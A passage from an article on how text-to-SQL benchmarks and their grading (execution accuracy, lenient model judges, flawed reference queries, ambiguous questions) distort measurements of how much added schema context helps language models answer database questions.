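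Flaws in the test could still cause some of the remaining failures. Tomitsuka and colleagues cite a report that an early release of BEAVER had duplicate values in columns meant to identify each row, and that some questions had no reference query. Chen, Wenz and colleagues report agreement of about 83% between annotators but give no score for people answering the questions, so it is unclear how close to 100% an expert would get.

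### The case that a clear schema is enough

*Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?* from the database company MotherDuck supports the opposite conclusion. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reached 94 to 95% accuracy on BIRD Mini-Dev without a semantic layer or column descriptions. However, the models had more than the schema to work with, because they could query the database through a connector and typically made six or seven calls per question.

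The result depends heavily on the grading. MotherDuck used 151 questions to develop its grading rules and kept the other 349 for a final test, which it ran on only two of the models. It then accepted more answers at each stage:

| Answers accepted | 151 questions | 349 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same result as the reference | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Also those matching a corrected reference | 73.1% | 58.5% |
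| Also those differing only in form | 78.8% | 65.5% |
| Also those approved by a model | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The corrections had almost no effect on the 349 questions because MotherDuck reviewed the references only for the other 151. It found 49 of those references wrong.

In the last stage, Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models under test, judged whether each remaining query answered the question. On the 349 questions, it approved about five in six of the answers that had failed every earlier check, including 57 with missing rows and 14 with no rows. Many of these answers may have been reasonable, but MotherDuck doesn't report how often people agreed with the judge.

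The corrections could also only raise the score, because MotherDuck looked for bad references only among the failures and continued to accept every answer that matched the original reference. Jin and Zhu's corrections, by contrast, changed the marking of an average of eight answers from right to wrong. The true accuracy on these questions is probably well above 58%, but the test gives little reason to trust the 94% figure.

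Even if the 94% score is correct, it is little evidence of accuracy at larger companies, because the test databases have seven tables on average and none has more than 13. In *The 7-Table Fallacy*, axiussdc accepts that good table design helps but objects that such a test is far from company data. MotherDuck acknowledges that the databases aren't company warehouses but still argues that most organisations would gain more from tidying their tables than from adding a semantic layer.

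Another MotherDuck study shows why the choice of database matters. MotherDuck's *Query-Log-Informed Schema Descriptions and their Impact on Text-to-SQL* compares BIRD with the company's own warehouse, which has more than 2,730 columns, many with similar names. Software wrote a description of each column from the way past queries had used it. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered questions with and without these descriptions:

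| | BIRD | MotherDuck's warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 34.8% | 36% |
| With descriptions | 36.8% | 52% |

Without descriptions, the model did about equally well on both databases. Adding them raised its score by 16 points on the warehouse and 2 on the other database. The warehouse test is small. All its scores are even percentages, as they would be with 50 questions, in which case the gain is eight more correct answers. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5-32B, did worse with the descriptions, falling from 18% to 8% on the warehouse.

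MotherDuck also changed its view of semantic layers after a test called DABStep, which has a simple schema but complicated rules for payment fees. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* reports that Gemini 3 Flash answered all 445 questions correctly when given a set of written definitions. A stronger model had repeatedly revised those definitions after seeing which of the same questions Gemini got wrong. The score shows that a cheap model can apply complex rules when they are written out for it, but not how well it would do on new questions.

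### How execution accuracy misjudges queries

Execution accuracy compares results, so a wrong query passes if it happens to return the right rows. One BIRD question asks who had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorts lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". Nothing in the original data revealed this mistake, so Jin and Zhu added a driver with an 11-minute lap. They had to change the data in this way for 6 of their 100 questions. Akbaş and colleagues mention that two unrelated queries also count as equivalent if both return no rows.

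A good query can also be marked wrong. MotherDuck found 30 answers that differed from the expected ones only by having extra columns, and three that differed only in rounding. In Spider 2.0-Snow, seven questions had an unstated requirement to remove quotation marks from the answers.

These mistakes affect measurements of context as well as overall scores. Suppose that a test accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, with and without the added context. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, then

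measured accuracy = a·p + b·(1 − p)

measured gain = (a − b) × true gain

If a judge accepts 80% of right answers (*a* = 0.8) and 10% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.1), a document that raises true accuracy from 50% to 70% appears to raise it from 45% to 59%. If the judge accepts every right answer and 80% of wrong ones, the same improvement appears as a rise from 90% to 94%. Such leniency may be one reason why adding column descriptions raised MotherDuck's BIRD scores by only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

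Test errors can also give a model credit for a wrong answer. The BIRD hint that equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12" leads a model to the same wrong column as the reference query. The model's answer is then marked correct, which makes the hint look useful.

### Questions with more than one answer

Jin and Zhu judged 78 of the 498 BIRD questions (16%) and 18 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (15%) to be ambiguous. The Grand Prix question, from their separate sample of 100, is also ambiguous, because the database contains several races with that name and the answer could be the driver's name or ID number. Company data can make this problem worse. *BenchPress* (2025) reports that several queries can often answer the same question in MIT's data warehouse, because its tables overlap in meaning and some of them store query results.

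Researchers can rewrite ambiguous questions, as Jin and Zhu did, or accept several answers. Both make grading fairer, but they can also stop a test from measuring whether the model uses the context it is given. A manager who asks for "average stock" usually won't specify whether this means per store or for the whole company. If the retailer has a definition, only one answer is right, and the test should check whether the model uses that definition. The reference queries must also follow the same definition throughout, as Google's study of conflicting conventions showed.

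### Models as judges

A model can recognise a reasonable answer that differs from the reference, but its reliability varies a lot with the task. Jin and Zhu's review used an agent that could query the database. People confirmed errors in 83% of the BIRD examples and 89% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples the agent flagged, and it found 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise had reported. The model that checked BIRD's training examples for Zhu and Choi found only about a quarter of the errors.

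The measured gap between two systems can also depend on the grading method. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* used two automatic judges to compare a new system with a simpler one on 209 BEAVER questions. One judge rated the new system's query better on 95 questions and the simpler system's better on 71, while the other judge's counts were 100 and 64. These ratings are only comparisons, so the query rated better can still be wrong.

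Better models won't fix every mistake of this kind. A judge given only the manager's question and the `stock` table has no more reason to reject 410 than the model that wrote the query. The judge also needs the company's definitions, and someone should compare its decisions with experts'. *BADGER* (2026) compared several automatic grading methods with expert labels on 150 queries from industry.

### What a good test of context needs

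To measure a document's effect, researchers should ask the same model the same questions with and without it, and report how many answers it corrects and how many it spoils. In Cube's test, the document corrected 22 of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and spoiled 5, a net gain of 17. If the document had no effect, chance would typically produce a difference of about √(22 + 5), or 5, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck.

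Experts should also audit the reference queries, including those for questions that models appear to get right, and add data on which correct queries and similar wrong ones return different results. Other experts should then answer the questions using the same material as the model. EntSQL's comparison with experts, for example, showed that most of its questions could be answered with the supplied hints.

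Finally, the schema and answers should be private, so that a model can't have learned them in training. Using private data makes other parts of the test harder. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) measured execution accuracy on only 102 company queries, because most couldn't be run again at scale. For the rest, it relied mainly on the similarity of the SQL and a model judge.

Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work at the company TextQL, avoid this problem by simulating a food delivery business with 235 tables. They published one version of its data and keep another, with different customers and answers, for grading. Every task has a working solution that uses only the data available to the model. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 out of 100 on 34.8% of the tasks, which include forecasting and detecting fraud as well as finding data.

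However, the simulated company is tidier than a real one. It has no outdated tables that contradict current ones, which the project's consultants called the biggest difference from their customers' systems. The researchers left such tables out because including them would make the right answer depend on undocumented conventions. A test of supplied context would need to include these tables and a document that states the conventions.
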